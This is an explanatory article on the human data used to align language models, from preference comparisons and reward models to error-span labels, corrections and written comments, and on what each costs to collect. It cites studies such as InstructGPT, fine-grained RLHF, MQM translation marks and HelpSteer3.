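# Human Data Beyond Preference Comparisons for Aligning Language Models, and What It Costs to Collect

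## What does a preference comparison tell a model, and what does it leave out?

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting it one piece at a time. Developers first train it on a very large amount of writing, much of it from the internet. The model then writes fluently but has no special tendency to do what a user asks, because following an instruction is a different task from continuing a web page. Aligning the model means training it further so that it behaves more as people want.

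That further training needs data from people, and most of the data comes from preference comparisons, in which a labeler reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A labeler is a person paid to judge, mark, correct or write material for training or testing a model. According to *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey not yet peer reviewed, most large alignment efforts still rely mainly on these comparisons, which are easy to collect but carry little information each.

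### From a choice to a trained model

Suppose a user asks how many tablets of an ordinary painkiller an adult can take in a day. Answer A opens with sympathy for the headache, explains the drug clearly, and gives a daily limit twice the correct one. Answer B gives the correct limit in one brusque sentence.

Developers usually use a labeler's choice between A and B to improve a model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to build InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Labelers first write answers from scratch, called demonstrations, and the developers train the model to imitate them. The model then produces several answers to each of a new set of prompts, and labelers rank the answers to each prompt. The developers use these rankings to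 train a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number.

Reinforcement learning comes last. The language model answers more prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because the reward model is accurate only on text that resembles its training data. Nobody reads the answers at this stage, so the comparisons affect the language model only through the single score the reward model gives each answer. Ouyang and colleagues ran this step on about 31,000 prompts with no human labels.

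The link between choices and scores is a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for the two answers. If the scores are equal, there is a 50% chance that a labeler picks A. That chance rises to 73% if A scores 1 point higher than B, and to about 95% if it scores 3 points higher. If the labeler in the example picks B, training raises r(B) and lowers r(A). The change is large if the reward model had scored A well above B, and small if it had already scored B higher.

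Developers can also leave out the reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) puts the language model itself into the Bradley–Terry formula. The method uses the same pairs to directly raise the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. This is simpler to run, but it adds no information beyond what the pairs contain.

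### What one choice omits

A choice between two options carries at most one bit, the information in a fair coin toss. The record is the same whether the labeler picked B because she knew the correct limit, because she dislikes chatty software, or because she had forty more pairs to get through and liked the short one.

In *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on RLHF, Lambert points out that a single score combines honesty, tone, format, length and taste with the effects of the labeler's culture and the interface she used. With enough pairs, training can partly separate these influences, provided that they vary independently. If the accurate answers in a dataset also tend to be long, the reward model will partly reward length. InstructGPT is a likely example of this problem. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that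 nobody could accurately predict the outcome. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this happened partly because they had told labelers to reward humility about what one knows, and the reward model learned to reward hedging in general.

Researchers have tried several ways to recover the reasons that preference comparisons leave out. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) uses a language model to infer which features of style, tone, harmlessness, background knowledge and informativeness lay behind each recorded choice. This is cheap, but the inferred reasons may not be the labeler's own. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) works on whole datasets, grouping the answers by topic and ranking the traits that the labels favor or penalize in each group. A developer can then see whether the labels favor a trait only on topics where it makes sense or on all of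 them. The most direct approach is to collect a second kind of data by asking the labelers themselves. In *From Weights to Words* (2026), labelers make their choice and then see plain sentences stating what the system would infer from it. They can affirm, remove or edit these sentences.

The choice also doesn't indicate which part of an answer it was based on. Answer A might be 150 words long with only one wrong word, the number, but the label applies to the whole answer.

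A preference comparison also doesn't record how serious a fault is. Doubling a painkiller's dose limit and misspelling its name would produce the same record. Some projects ask labelers how strongly they prefer an answer. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale running from strong preference for one answer to strong preference for the other, but according to *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's book on RLHF, the developers still reduced those ratings to a binary signal before training the reward model. In principle, the Bradley–Terry formula recovers some information about strength of preference, because a lopsided vote implies a large gap in scores. That requires many votes on the same or similar pairs, and the gap still measures how reliably people prefer one answer, not how much harm the other would do. A spelling mistake that everyone notices can produce a larger gap than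 a dangerous dose that one labeler in five recognizes.

Finally, both answers may be unacceptable. Rafailov and colleagues restate the known result that adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt changes none of the predicted choices. For example, subtracting 100 from the scores of both A and B leaves the probability exactly the same. They also prove that this ambiguity doesn't harm the optimization, since all such scorings lead to the same best model. But the comparison omits how A and B rank against answers outside the pair. A labeler who could reject both would be placing them below some third answer, perhaps a referral to a pharmacist, and a plain comparison doesn't let the labeler record that. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative shown, and that sometimes every answer on the screen is wrong.

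A "tie" button adds only limited information, because a labeler can press it for two excellent answers or two dangerous ones. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) compares the labeling interfaces used in well-known projects. An early one, for judging clips of simulated agents, had separate keys for "tie" and "can't tell", neither of which meant "both bad".

The information missing from comparisons may matter less than it seems. The survey of complex feedback analyzed HelpSteer3, an NVIDIA dataset in which labelers gave a choice, a score and written reasons for each pair. The choices alone held most of the information needed to predict which answer the majority preferred, and the scores and comments added only a little. I would give this result limited weight, since the thing predicted was itself a preference, which we should expect choices to predict well.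 In the same data, the written reasons carried about 0.9 bits of information about how strongly a labeler preferred an answer, beyond the direction of the choice. The survey's conclusion seems right that choices are enough to find the general direction, while finding the faulty step in a chain of reasoning takes richer feedback.

### How InstructGPT's comparisons came about

Training on comparisons does work. Labelers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. Labelers who had produced none of the training data agreed.

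OpenAI hired only about 40 contractors, through Upwork and Scale AI, after a screening test that checked, among other things, whether candidates agreed with the researchers on rankings and on what counts as sensitive speech. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time, for roughly 33,000 training prompts. Nine answers yield 36 pairs, but many of the pairs are redundant. If A ranks above B and B above C, then A must rank above C, so a full ranking of nine holds at most about 18 bits of information. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data.

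Two labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Random choices would agree 50% of the time, so the signal is noisier than 72.6% suggests. A rough calculation that assumes all pairs are equally hard implies that each labeler picks the generally favored answer about 84% of the time, and that one label carries about a third of a bit of information on which answer that is. Collecting several labels per pair would average out some of the noise and show where people really disagree, but OpenAI had most comparisons labeled only once to save money.

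The instructions also affected which answer a labeler should choose. For the training data, labelers prioritized helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations they did the reverse, and the guidelines named medical advice as a high-stakes field. A labeler might just be able to defend choosing the warm, thorough Answer A under the training instructions but not under the evaluation instructions, and the label would look the same in the data either way.

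For evaluation, OpenAI also had labelers mark individual answers for specific faults, such as making things up or giving harmful advice. Collecting richer labels was therefore already feasible in 2022, but the reward model's training formula used only the rankings. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that comparisons are "not necessarily the most efficient way of providing an alignment signal" and that labelers could instead edit answers or write critiques of them. To reduce harmful output, they separately proposed having labelers look for the model's worst behavior and adding those examples to the dataset.

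### Choosing from a larger set

Why should an edit be worth more than a choice? Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a way to put the two on one footing. They treat every kind of feedback as a choice of some option c from a set C, made with probability

P(c) = exp(β·r(c)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′)), summing over every option c′ in C

where r(c) is the reward of the behavior that the option stands for. The number β describes how dependable the person is. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she almost always takes the best option. Put just A and B in the set, let β = 1, and the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

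Kinds of feedback differ in the set of options the person chooses from. In a comparison, the set has two options, and the labeler sees both. Jeon and colleagues had robots in mind, where a correction is a push on the moving arm and the set is every push the person could have given. Text editing is a natural analogy. A labeler who corrects the limit in Answer A has chosen that version over all the other edits she could have made. Her choice implies that her version is better than the original and also better than a version with a shorter greeting and the same wrong number. A comparison of A with B could never establish the latter. If 1,024 edits were equally likely beforehand, her choice would carry up to 10 bits of information.

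How much of the information in a correction reaches the model depends on the training method. Jeon and colleagues describe a case they call improvement, in which the set of options contains only the original and the improved version. A correction treated this way provides at most one bit, like any other comparison between two options, so a developer can pay for an edit and then discard most of the information in it.

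The larger set also brings a risk, because nobody observes it and it has to be guessed. If the labeler corrects the number but overlooks a missing warning about alcohol, the formula treats the omission as something she considered and approved. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong guess can make the inferred reward worse.

They also show how to choose which kind of feedback to ask a person for next, by picking the one with the highest expected information gain and, if desired, accounting for the human time it takes. In their small simulated environments, demonstrations were best at first, when little was known about the reward, and comparisons were best later, for fine adjustment. InstructGPT used the same order, but toy simulations are weak evidence about language models.

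### The other kinds of data

| Kind of data | What a person supplies | For the painkiller question |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | An answer written from scratch for the model to imitate | A friendly answer with the right limit |
| Error-type label | A mark on a stretch of an answer, naming the kind of fault | "Factual error" on the number in A |
| Correction | An edited version of the model's answer | A with the number replaced |
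| Written comment | An explanation in ordinary language of what is wrong or how to improve it | "The limit is double the safe one. Keep the tone." |
| Step label | A judgment of one step of reasoning, or of one action in a longer task | A mark on the line where the arithmetic went wrong |
| Rubric | A list of weighted criteria for a prompt or a kind of prompt | Many points for the right limit, few for warmth |
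| Expert harm label | A specialist's judgment of damage that a lay reader would miss | A pharmacist's flag on a missing warning |
| User signal | A user's reaction, or a later outcome | A thumbs-down, or a worried follow-up question |

Lambert's lecture describes these richer signals as harder to collect and not much used in practice. Three trade-offs largely explain why.

**Cost** is the labeler's time, plus the work of managing the project. Comparisons start with an advantage, since it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. They also go stale. Developers prefer on-policy data, which for preference data means judgments of answers from the model in training or its close relatives, because different models write and fail in different ways. A new model may therefore need new comparisons. Demonstrations escape this particular problem. (Developers can replace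 some human judgments with AI feedback, i.e. judgments from another model.)

**Expertise** is what the labeler has to know. Anyone can see that Answer A is friendlier, but picking B for the right reason takes knowledge of the drug or the patience to look it up. A more elaborate form does not supply that knowledge, and a labeler who believes the wrong limit will confidently write a wrong correction.

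**Coverage** is the range of people, languages, situations and failures in the data. About 96% of InstructGPT's dataset was in English, and its labelers were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. Gaps in the prompts can also cause errors. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues attributed this to having few training prompts with a false premise. More careful judgments on the existing prompts would not have filled that gap.

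## What is gained by labeling the type and place of each error?

An error-type label records where an answer goes wrong and in what way, which a preference comparison does not. To make one, a labeler reads a single answer, highlights the faulty text (a span), and picks the type of error from a fixed list.

Later studies start from an experiment in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023). The model, T5-large, had to write one-paragraph answers to ambiguous factual questions, using Wikipedia passages supplied with each question. For example, a good answer to "Who was prime minister of Canada in 1920?" names two people, because the office changed hands that year.

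The dataset had 3,853 training questions. Wu and colleagues first trained the model to imitate human-written answers to 1,000 of them. The model then answered the remaining roughly 2,850 questions, and labelers marked the errors in one answer per question.

### How the labelers worked

Wu and colleagues recruited labelers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept 15 people after reviewing about 70 qualifying tests. The labelers highlighted each error as narrowly as possible and marked it as irrelevant, repetitive, inconsistent with the passages, unverifiable from the passages, or incoherent. If several labels applied, they used only the first in that order, so a false statement that was also irrelevant counted as irrelevant. They then listed the passage sentences containing information the answer should have included, and corrected the answer with small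 edits.

For training, the researchers reduced all this to three error types:

- irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, judged for each sub-sentence (a stretch between commas or semicolons);
- incorrect or unverifiable facts, judged for each sentence;
- missing information, judged for the whole answer.

They chose these levels of detail after checking how well labelers agreed. On 300 answers that two people marked independently, the labelers rarely marked exactly the same spans. But they agreed on 83% of sub-sentences about the first type of error, on 92% of sentences about the second, and on 85% of answers about the third, missing information. Some of this agreement is due to chance. Three-quarters of the answers had information missing, so two people guessing at that rate would agree 62.5% of the time. Only about half of the sub-sentences had an error of the first type, so guessing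 would produce agreement only about 50% of the time, which makes the 83% stronger evidence of agreement than the 85%.

Labeling the errors took about 6 minutes a question, as did preference comparisons by the same people. But for the comparisons, a labeler read four answers and judged all six possible pairs, while for the error labels she read, marked and corrected only one answer. Writing an answer from scratch takes about 15 minutes, according to the original dataset's creators. Both labeling jobs probably went faster because people could see a human-written reference answer, which most projects won't have.

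### From marks to rewards

Wu and colleagues trained one reward model for each error type. The relevance model returns +1 for a sub-sentence it classifies as free of error and −1 otherwise. The fact model does the same for each sentence, after reading the passages. The completeness model gives the whole answer a single score. They trained it with the Bradley–Terry formula on 6,821 pairs of answers, which they built from the corrections rather than the error marks. In each pair, the answer counted as more complete was the one that used more of the passage sentences found in the corrected version.

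The rewards then combine as follows:

r(t) = Σₖ Σⱼ [segment j of type k ends at t] · wₖ · Rₖ(j) − β · log(P(t) / P₀(t))

Here r(t) is the reward for the token (a word or piece of a word) at position t. The index k runs over the three error types, and j runs over the segments for each type, which can be sub-sentences, sentences or the whole answer. The square bracket equals 1 if segment j ends at token t and 0 otherwise. Rₖ(j) is the reward model's score for the segment, and wₖ is the weight of the error type: 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness.

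The last term is a penalty for drifting from the initial model. P(t) is the token's probability under the model in training, and P₀(t) is its probability under the initial model. With β at 0.3, the penalty for a token whose probability has doubled is 0.3 × log 2, or about 0.21.

Suppose Answer A has only three sentences, and the correct limit is eight tablets. Leaving out completeness and the drift penalty, the rewards would be:

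| Sentence in Answer A | Relevance | Facts | Reward at the end of the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry to hear about your headache." | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| "This drug relieves pain and lowers fever." | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| "An adult can take up to sixteen tablets a day." | +0.3 | −0.5 | −0.2 |

With the same two opening sentences, a third sentence giving the right limit would score +0.8 instead of −0.2. This gives the model a strong signal at the sentence that needs to change. In ordinary RLHF, the only score comes after the last word, and the algorithm has to estimate from many sampled answers which words were responsible for it.

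The totals are less reassuring because Answer A scores +0.8, the same as Answer B receives for its single correct sentence. Each acceptable sentence adds to the score, so harmless sentences can offset a dangerous one. The formula also subtracts the same 0.5 for a doubled dose as for a wrong date in the drug's history.

### What the question-answering experiment found

For comparison, Wu and colleagues trained a second model by ordinary RLHF, using the preference comparisons. Labelers then marked the errors in both models' answers to 200 test questions. The model trained on error labels made fewer factual and relevance errors. In direct comparisons, its answers were more complete 19.5% of the time, less complete 9.5% of the time, and equally complete the rest of the time. The ordinary RLHF model also made fewer factual errors than the model it started from, but its answers contained more irrelevant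 and repetitive text.

The fact model's own scores show a similar pattern. It classified 74.9% of the initial model's sentences as free of factual error, against 78.1% after ordinary RLHF and 81.6% after training on error labels. These figures may overstate the benefit of error labels, since the same fact model supplied the rewards for that training.

Overall preference was much closer. Labelers preferred the answers from error-label training on 30.5% of questions (61) and those from ordinary RLHF on 24.5% (49), with ties on the remaining 45%. Chance could easily produce that gap, but it is a less likely explanation for the completeness result of 39 wins against 19. So the error labels reduced the faults that people had defined in advance, but it isn't clear that people liked the answers more. Still, ordinary RLHF didn't do better on overall preference, even though it was trained directly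 on it.

One likely reason is that its reward model was poor. On new pairs it agreed with the labelers only 57.2% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The completeness model reached 70.9% on its own pairs. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that a narrow question about a long answer is easier to judge, and to learn, than a general one. That's plausible, but the reward model's low accuracy also means that the error labels were compared with a weak baseline.

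The model trained on error labels also produced more factual and more complete text than one trained to imitate human-written answers to all the training questions, even though writing an answer took more than twice as long as marking one.

### Using marks to rewrite the answer

The marks have uses besides training a reward model. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) showed the marks to the model that wrote the answer and asked it to fix the faults.

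Four labelers read long answers by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to demanding questions about restaurant reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and research papers. They highlighted what they liked and disliked and ticked reasons from a list, such as being too wordy or factually wrong. In 277 answers they marked 1,303 disliked spans, nearly five per answer, and only 145 liked ones. The model then rewrote each answer one disliked span at a time, from left to right.

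In Answer A, a labeler might mark the opening sentence as adding nothing useful and the dose as factually wrong. Llama would replace the opening first and then the dose. This gives three versions of the answer and two preference pairs, with the later version preferred in each. The versions in the second pair differ only in the dose, so the dose must be the reason for the preference, whereas an ordinary pair of independent answers differs in dozens of ways.

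Marking spans added little time. Annotators took 455 seconds per pair of answers with the full procedure, which included choosing the better answer, and 419 seconds when they only chose, a difference of 9%. Reading a difficult question and two long answers probably takes most of the time in either case, which would also explain why Wu's two labeling jobs took equally long. Marking spans might add proportionally more time for short answers.

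CH-Wang and colleagues trained Llama on several versions of this data and had people compare the resulting models' answers. They summarized the votes as Elo scores, the rating system used in chess:

| Training data | Human-judged Elo | 95% interval for the difference from the best model |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 1383 | −305 to −71 |
| Fully rewritten answers, for imitation only | 1377 | −310 to −70 |
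| Ordinary preference comparisons | 1465 | −247 to −4 |
| Pairs made from the first edit only | 1525 | −183 to +52 |
| Pairs of original and full rewrite | 1612 | −155 to +52 |
| A sample of the individual edits | 1620 | −120 to +105 |
| All the individual edits | 1634 | (best) |

The 169-point gap means that the best model should beat the one trained on ordinary comparisons about 73% of the time. But the interval is wide, from 4 to 247 points (a win rate of 51% to 81%), because the human evaluation used only 40 prompts and 263 comparisons. With a GPT-4-based judge, the gap was larger, at 253 points on 138 prompts. The improvement is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

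We also can't credit all of the gain to the labels. Llama used the marks to write better text, and CH-Wang and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on rewrites made without human marks. They say they haven't yet tried having a language model supply the marks. Without these comparisons, we can't tell how much the labelers contributed and how much would have come from simply asking Llama to improve its own answers.

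The ordinary-comparison model was also at a disadvantage because, unlike the other preference-trained models, it hadn't first learned to imitate the rewritten answers. That step had no effect by itself, as the second row of the table shows, but it may have prepared the other models for preference training. The dataset of 277 ordinary pairs was tiny compared with InstructGPT's. The model was small too, at 8 billion parameters, and CH-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not improve today's leading models.

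All the labelers marked the same 100 items. Their agreement was negligible on exact spans and reasons, and moderate on which answer was better, with a kappa of 0.47 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). CH-Wang and colleagues argue that the mismatched spans and reasons aren't real disagreement, because nobody asked the labelers to find every fault, and one person may leave out something that she would accept if another pointed it out. That's reasonable for matters of taste, but the researchers didn't test it by showing labelers each other's marks. Wu's labelers also disagreed about span boundaries, and their agreement was respectable only at the level of the sentence or sub-sentence. Developers who use such marks should probably not give much weight to the exact words a labeler highlighted.

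### Error lists with severity: machine translation

Translation researchers have a more developed system for marking errors, called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). Professional translators highlight each error in a translation and give it a category and a severity. The categories listed in *PAMT* (2026), a method for training translation models, include mistranslation, omission, text left untranslated, and addition of something absent from the source.

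*Learning from others' mistakes* (Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues, 2024) describes weights that turn the severity of each translation error into a number. A major error counts for 5 points, a minor one for 1, and a minor punctuation error for 0.1. Output that isn't a translation counts for 25. A translator who saw "eight tablets" become "sixteen tablets" in a patient leaflet would presumably mark a major mistranslation, which counts as much as fifty minor punctuation errors. Wu's reward formula doesn't distinguish errors by severity.

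Annual translation competitions have produced many of these marks, and developers now train models on them. In *TranslateGemma Technical Report*, the Google Translate Research Team (2026) fine-tuned a version of its Gemma 3 model on MQM marks from 2020 to 2023 to mark errors in new translations. During reinforcement learning, this error-marking model supplied rewards for particular spans, which the team added to rewards for the whole translation.

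Professional translators then graded the results in ten language pairs, again with MQM. The largest new model had fewer or milder errors than the original Gemma 3 in seven of them. For example, its error score fell from 4.7 to 3.1 for English to Marathi and from 5.2 to 4.2 for English to Swihili. The two pairs into German showed practically no change, and Japanese to English got worse, from 11.6 to 13.4. The training also included new example translations and four other sources of reward, and the team reports no test without the span rewards. The results therefore show that MQM marks can be part of a successful training method, but we can't tell how much they contributed.

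A model that marks errors can also be wrong. Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, mark errors in translations that people had also marked. Only 14% of the text the model marked was inside an error that people had marked, and it caught 29% of the text that people had marked. Some of the mismatch may come from error boundaries that people wouldn't agree on either, and newer models may do better.

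The severity weights may also need changing, because they were designed for grading. In *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024) tried several scales when training an English–French system with rewards for individual words. They measured quality with COMET-22, an automatic score on which higher is better. The system scored 86.01 before reinforcement learning, 85.97 after training with the standard MQM weights, and 85.87 with a plain right-or-wrong mark. It reached 87.17 with a gentler scale that gave 8 points to a correct word, 4 to a minor error, 2 to a major one and 1 to a critical one. Ramos and colleagues think that abrupt jumps in reward destabilize training. If so, the choice of weights can matter as much as having the labels.

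### Does the place help by itself?

Wu's question-answering experiment changed the type and the place of the feedback at once. Three other experiments come closer to testing the place alone.

A second experiment in the same paper aimed to reduce toxic language and used no new human labels. The reward came from Perspective, an existing classifier that rates text from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic). Wu and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-2 with a single reward for the finished text, equal to 1 minus its toxicity. A second copy received a reward after every sentence, equal to the toxicity before that sentence minus the toxicity after it. These rewards add up to the toxicity at the start minus the toxicity at the end. The two schemes therefore gave the same text the same total reward, up to a constant, and differed mainly in when the reward arrived.

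Toxicity fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single reward and to 0.081 with the sentence rewards. These scores are averages over the worst of four attempts at each prompt. The text also remained more fluent by an automatic measure. The two copies used somewhat different training settings, but this is good evidence that a model learns faster when the reward is in the right place. The comparison did not test whether people can provide such rewards reliably.

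Zhang and colleagues tested human marks directly, using about 28,000 English–German and 31,000 Chinese–English translations with MQM labels. Their method needs no reward model. It trains the translation model to imitate everything before the first error and to make each marked span less likely, by adding the loss

−|w| · log(1 − p)

where p is the probability that the model gives the whole span and w is the severity weight. The loss is large when the model is likely to repeat the error and close to zero when it isn't. Because p belongs to the span as a whole, the model can lower it by avoiding one bad word, without unlearning the harmless words around it. The method ignores any correct text after the first error, because that text continues a sentence that should have gone differently.

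A second version trained the model to imitate translations with no errors and penalized the whole of any other translation. On an automatic scale where lower is better, English–German scored 2.88 with the error marks and 3.16 without them. Chinese–English showed no real difference, at 3.97 and 3.99. About three-fifths of the English–German gain came from ignoring the text after the first error, so a good part of the value therefore lay in knowing where that error was. The category of an error affected training only in that minor punctuation errors had a lower weight. Zhang and colleagues didn't have people judge the final translations.

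Ramos and colleagues compared rewards for individual words with a reward for the whole text, both from automatic graders of the same family. Two professional translators gave translations from the two approaches about equal scores on a set of mostly short texts. On a newer set with longer texts, the word-level approach scored 2.3 points higher out of 100, and its advantage grew with length. This makes sense, because it is harder to locate an error from a single low score when the text is a page long than when it is a six-word sentence.

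### What the type adds

The clearest use of error types is to control trade-offs that a developer can't adjust with a single preference score. When Wu and colleagues lowered the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2 and held the other two weights fixed, answers became 46% longer. The share of sentences that their fact model judged correct rose from 76% to 86%, but the share of sub-sentences judged relevant fell from 64% to 43%. Removing the relevance reward altogether led the model to copy large parts of the passages. Without the fact reward, it answered directly and invented more.

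Error types also help people see what went wrong. The categories in the *TranslateGemma Technical Report* showed that the Japanese–English model had become worse at names but made fewer errors of other kinds. An overall score would have shown only that quality fell.

But more categories don't automatically make a better reward model. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared models that predicted how much people would like about 5,000 computer-generated images. One model learned directly from people's overall ratings. Others first predicted up to a dozen separate qualities, such as whether the image was distorted or whether its objects matched the request, then combined these into an overall rating. The direct model predicted new ratings better and needed fewer labels. This is limited evidence about human labeling, since another AI model had supplied the labels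 for the separate qualities. In a controlled test where the researchers knew which qualities mattered, the detailed labels did help.

The list of error types therefore has to match what people care about in the task. Under Wu's guidelines, labelers would mark the sympathy in Answer A as irrelevant, which suits an encyclopedia question better than a question from someone with a headache. CH-Wang and colleagues based their list on a pilot study in which three people explained in their own words what they liked and disliked in 100 answers. They expect tutoring, therapy or programming would each need a new list. Ordinary preference comparisons need no such list, so a developer can start collecting them sooner.

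## Do corrections and written comments teach more than a ranking?

Demonstrations, corrections and written comments can show what an answer should have contained, while an error-type label only identifies what is wrong with it. Each of the three requires different work from the labeler.

To write a demonstration in the painkiller example, a labeler has to know the daily limit and compose a clear, friendly answer from scratch. To correct Answer A, she also has to know the limit, but she only has to change "sixteen" to "eight". To write a comment, she may not need to know the limit, because "That sounds like far too many, check the leaflet" is useful even if she only suspects a mistake. But the model then has to find the right number itself, and a model that wrote "sixteen" may well replace it with "twelve".

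### Training on corrections

The simplest way to use a correction is to treat the edited answer as a demonstration and train the model to imitate it. Training then lowers the loss

−Σ log P(word | the prompt and all earlier words), summed over the words of the edited answer

But the model wrote most of those words itself, so training mostly raises the probability of text it would have written anyway. Suppose the corrected Answer A has 150 words, and the model gives "eight" a probability of 0.2 and every other word a probability of 0.9. Then "eight", the only word the labeler changed, accounts for only about 9% of the loss.

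Developers can instead pair the correction with the original and train on the pair as a preference. The words before the change are identical in both versions, so their probabilities cancel out in Direct Preference Optimization, and training concentrates on the number and whatever follows it.

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, used such pairs to train a reward model for good prose. The data came from their earlier study, *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), in which people with training in creative writing edited 1,282 machine-written paragraphs, making about eight edits to each. Each paragraph had a quality score from 1 to 10 before and after editing. The researchers trained a small model on 1,000 of the paragraphs to pick the edited version from a pair and to predict both scores.

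They then tested how often it agreed with people's judgments of other writing. The table compares it with o3, a general reasoning model from OpenAI, and with Pangram, a commercial detector of machine-written text:

| What people compared | Trained on edits | o3 | Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and machine writing | 99.8% | 67.7% | 100.0% |
| Long pieces by people and models | 80.6% | 85.4% | 72.6% |
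| New paragraphs from the editing study | 72.6% | 41.4% | 56.5% |
| Award-winning authors and writing students | 67.3% | 67.5% | 47.3% |
| Models' answers, judged by the public | 51.0% | 59.6% | 48.4% |

The edit-trained model averages 74.3%, against 64.3% for o3. But its near-perfect score in the first row only required telling human from machine writing, which Pangram does just as well. Without that row, the averages are 67.9% and 63.5%, and the remaining advantage comes entirely from paragraphs like those the model was trained on. It was no better than o3 at telling award-winning authors from students, and no better than chance at predicting the public's votes.

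A thousand corrected paragraphs were enough to teach a model what these editors value, which differs from what the public votes for. Whether that is a fault depends on whose taste the developer wants the model to follow.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also trained GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B to imitate the editing by finding weak phrases and replacing them. For each of 100 drafts, the editing model wrote 20 new versions, and the researchers threw out any that their reward model scored below the draft. Nine professional writers then ranked the draft, a randomly chosen remaining version, and the highest-scoring version. The average ranks were 2.26, 2.09 and 1.58, where 1 is best. Editing therefore accounted for about a quarter of the improvement, and picking the highest-scoring version accounted for the rest.

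### Turning comments into training data

A model asked about painkillers should give an answer rather than imitate a comment on one, so the developer first has to turn the comment into a better answer. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) had the model do this itself. They tested the method, which they called imitation learning from language feedback, on summaries of Reddit posts.

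First, the model drafts a summary, and a labeler comments on its most important shortcoming. The model then reads the post, the draft and the comment, and writes five revisions. To choose among these, the researchers ask the model whether each revision incorporates the comment, and give it the score

R = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

averaged over five wordings of the question. Finally, they train a model to produce the highest-scoring revision from the post alone, without the draft or the comment. In the painkiller example, one revision might fix the number while another just removes it. The score should favor the first, and the trained model should then give the right limit at the first attempt.

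The experiment is unusually useful because the same labeler supplied a preference comparison, a comment and a summary of her own for each post. There were 5,000 posts for training. Evaluators then compared the models' summaries of 698 other posts with summaries written by people:

| Training | Preferred to the human-written summary |
|---|---|
| None (the model that wrote the drafts) | 22.5% |
| Imitating the drafts | 27.3% |
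| Imitating the labelers' summaries (demonstrations) | 28.9% |
| Imitating revisions based on comments | 31.3% |
| Comments and preference comparisons together | 50.8% |

Each figure has a standard error of under 2 points, so the 2.4-point gap between comments and demonstrations could easily be chance. But comments also came out ahead with 100 and with 1,000 posts, which is surprising because the labelers' own summaries were generally better than the revisions. Scheurer and colleagues suggest that revisions are easier for a model to learn from. After training on 1,000 examples of each kind, the model predicted new revisions better than it predicted new human summaries.

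Comparisons taught the models more than comments did, at least as the researchers used them. A reward model trained on the comparisons picked the best of 64 summaries of each post, and its picks beat the summaries from every model trained by imitation alone. The test favored the reward model, because the other models wrote only one summary per post. The last row of the table shows the two methods combined, where the reward model chose among 64 summaries from the comment-trained model. That figure comes from a separate round of judging, but Scheurer and colleagues seem right that the two kinds of data taught the models different things.

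The researchers also asked the model to improve its drafts without any comment, a check that was missing from the experiment on rewriting marked spans. People preferred these revisions to the drafts 59.4% of the time, compared with 63.9% for revisions made with the comment and 69.1% for the best of five revisions. So about two-thirds of the improvement in a single revision needed no human comment.

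The comment made a bigger difference to which fault the model fixed. The model addressed the labeler's main point in 31% of revisions without the comment and in 50% with it. The model was a version of GPT-3. Current models follow instructions much better, so they may benefit more from comments, and also from simply being asked for a second attempt.

### Separate models for commenting and editing

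NVIDIA collected both comments and corrections on a much larger scale. For *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recruited over 7,000 labelers in more than 80 countries to comment on models' answers to general, scientific, programming and multilingual questions. Labelers wrote 2 to 10 sentences per comment, beginning with whether the answer was not, slightly, partially, mostly or perfectly helpful.

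Three to five people commented on each answer. The researchers kept the three whose verdicts agreed most, because the outliers they inspected tended to be mistaken. This is a sensible way to remove careless work, but in the painkiller example it could remove the only labeler who recognized the overdose.

Other labelers then edited the answers to follow the comments. They skipped answers that most people had called perfectly helpful, and those that most had called not helpful, which would have needed rewriting from scratch. At first, many editors ignored the comments and changed whatever they disliked. These edits made the answers 122 characters shorter on average, probably because deleting text is easier than writing it. Edits that followed the comments made the answers 33 characters longer on average. NVIDIA ended up with comments on about 82,000 answers and edits of about 14,500.

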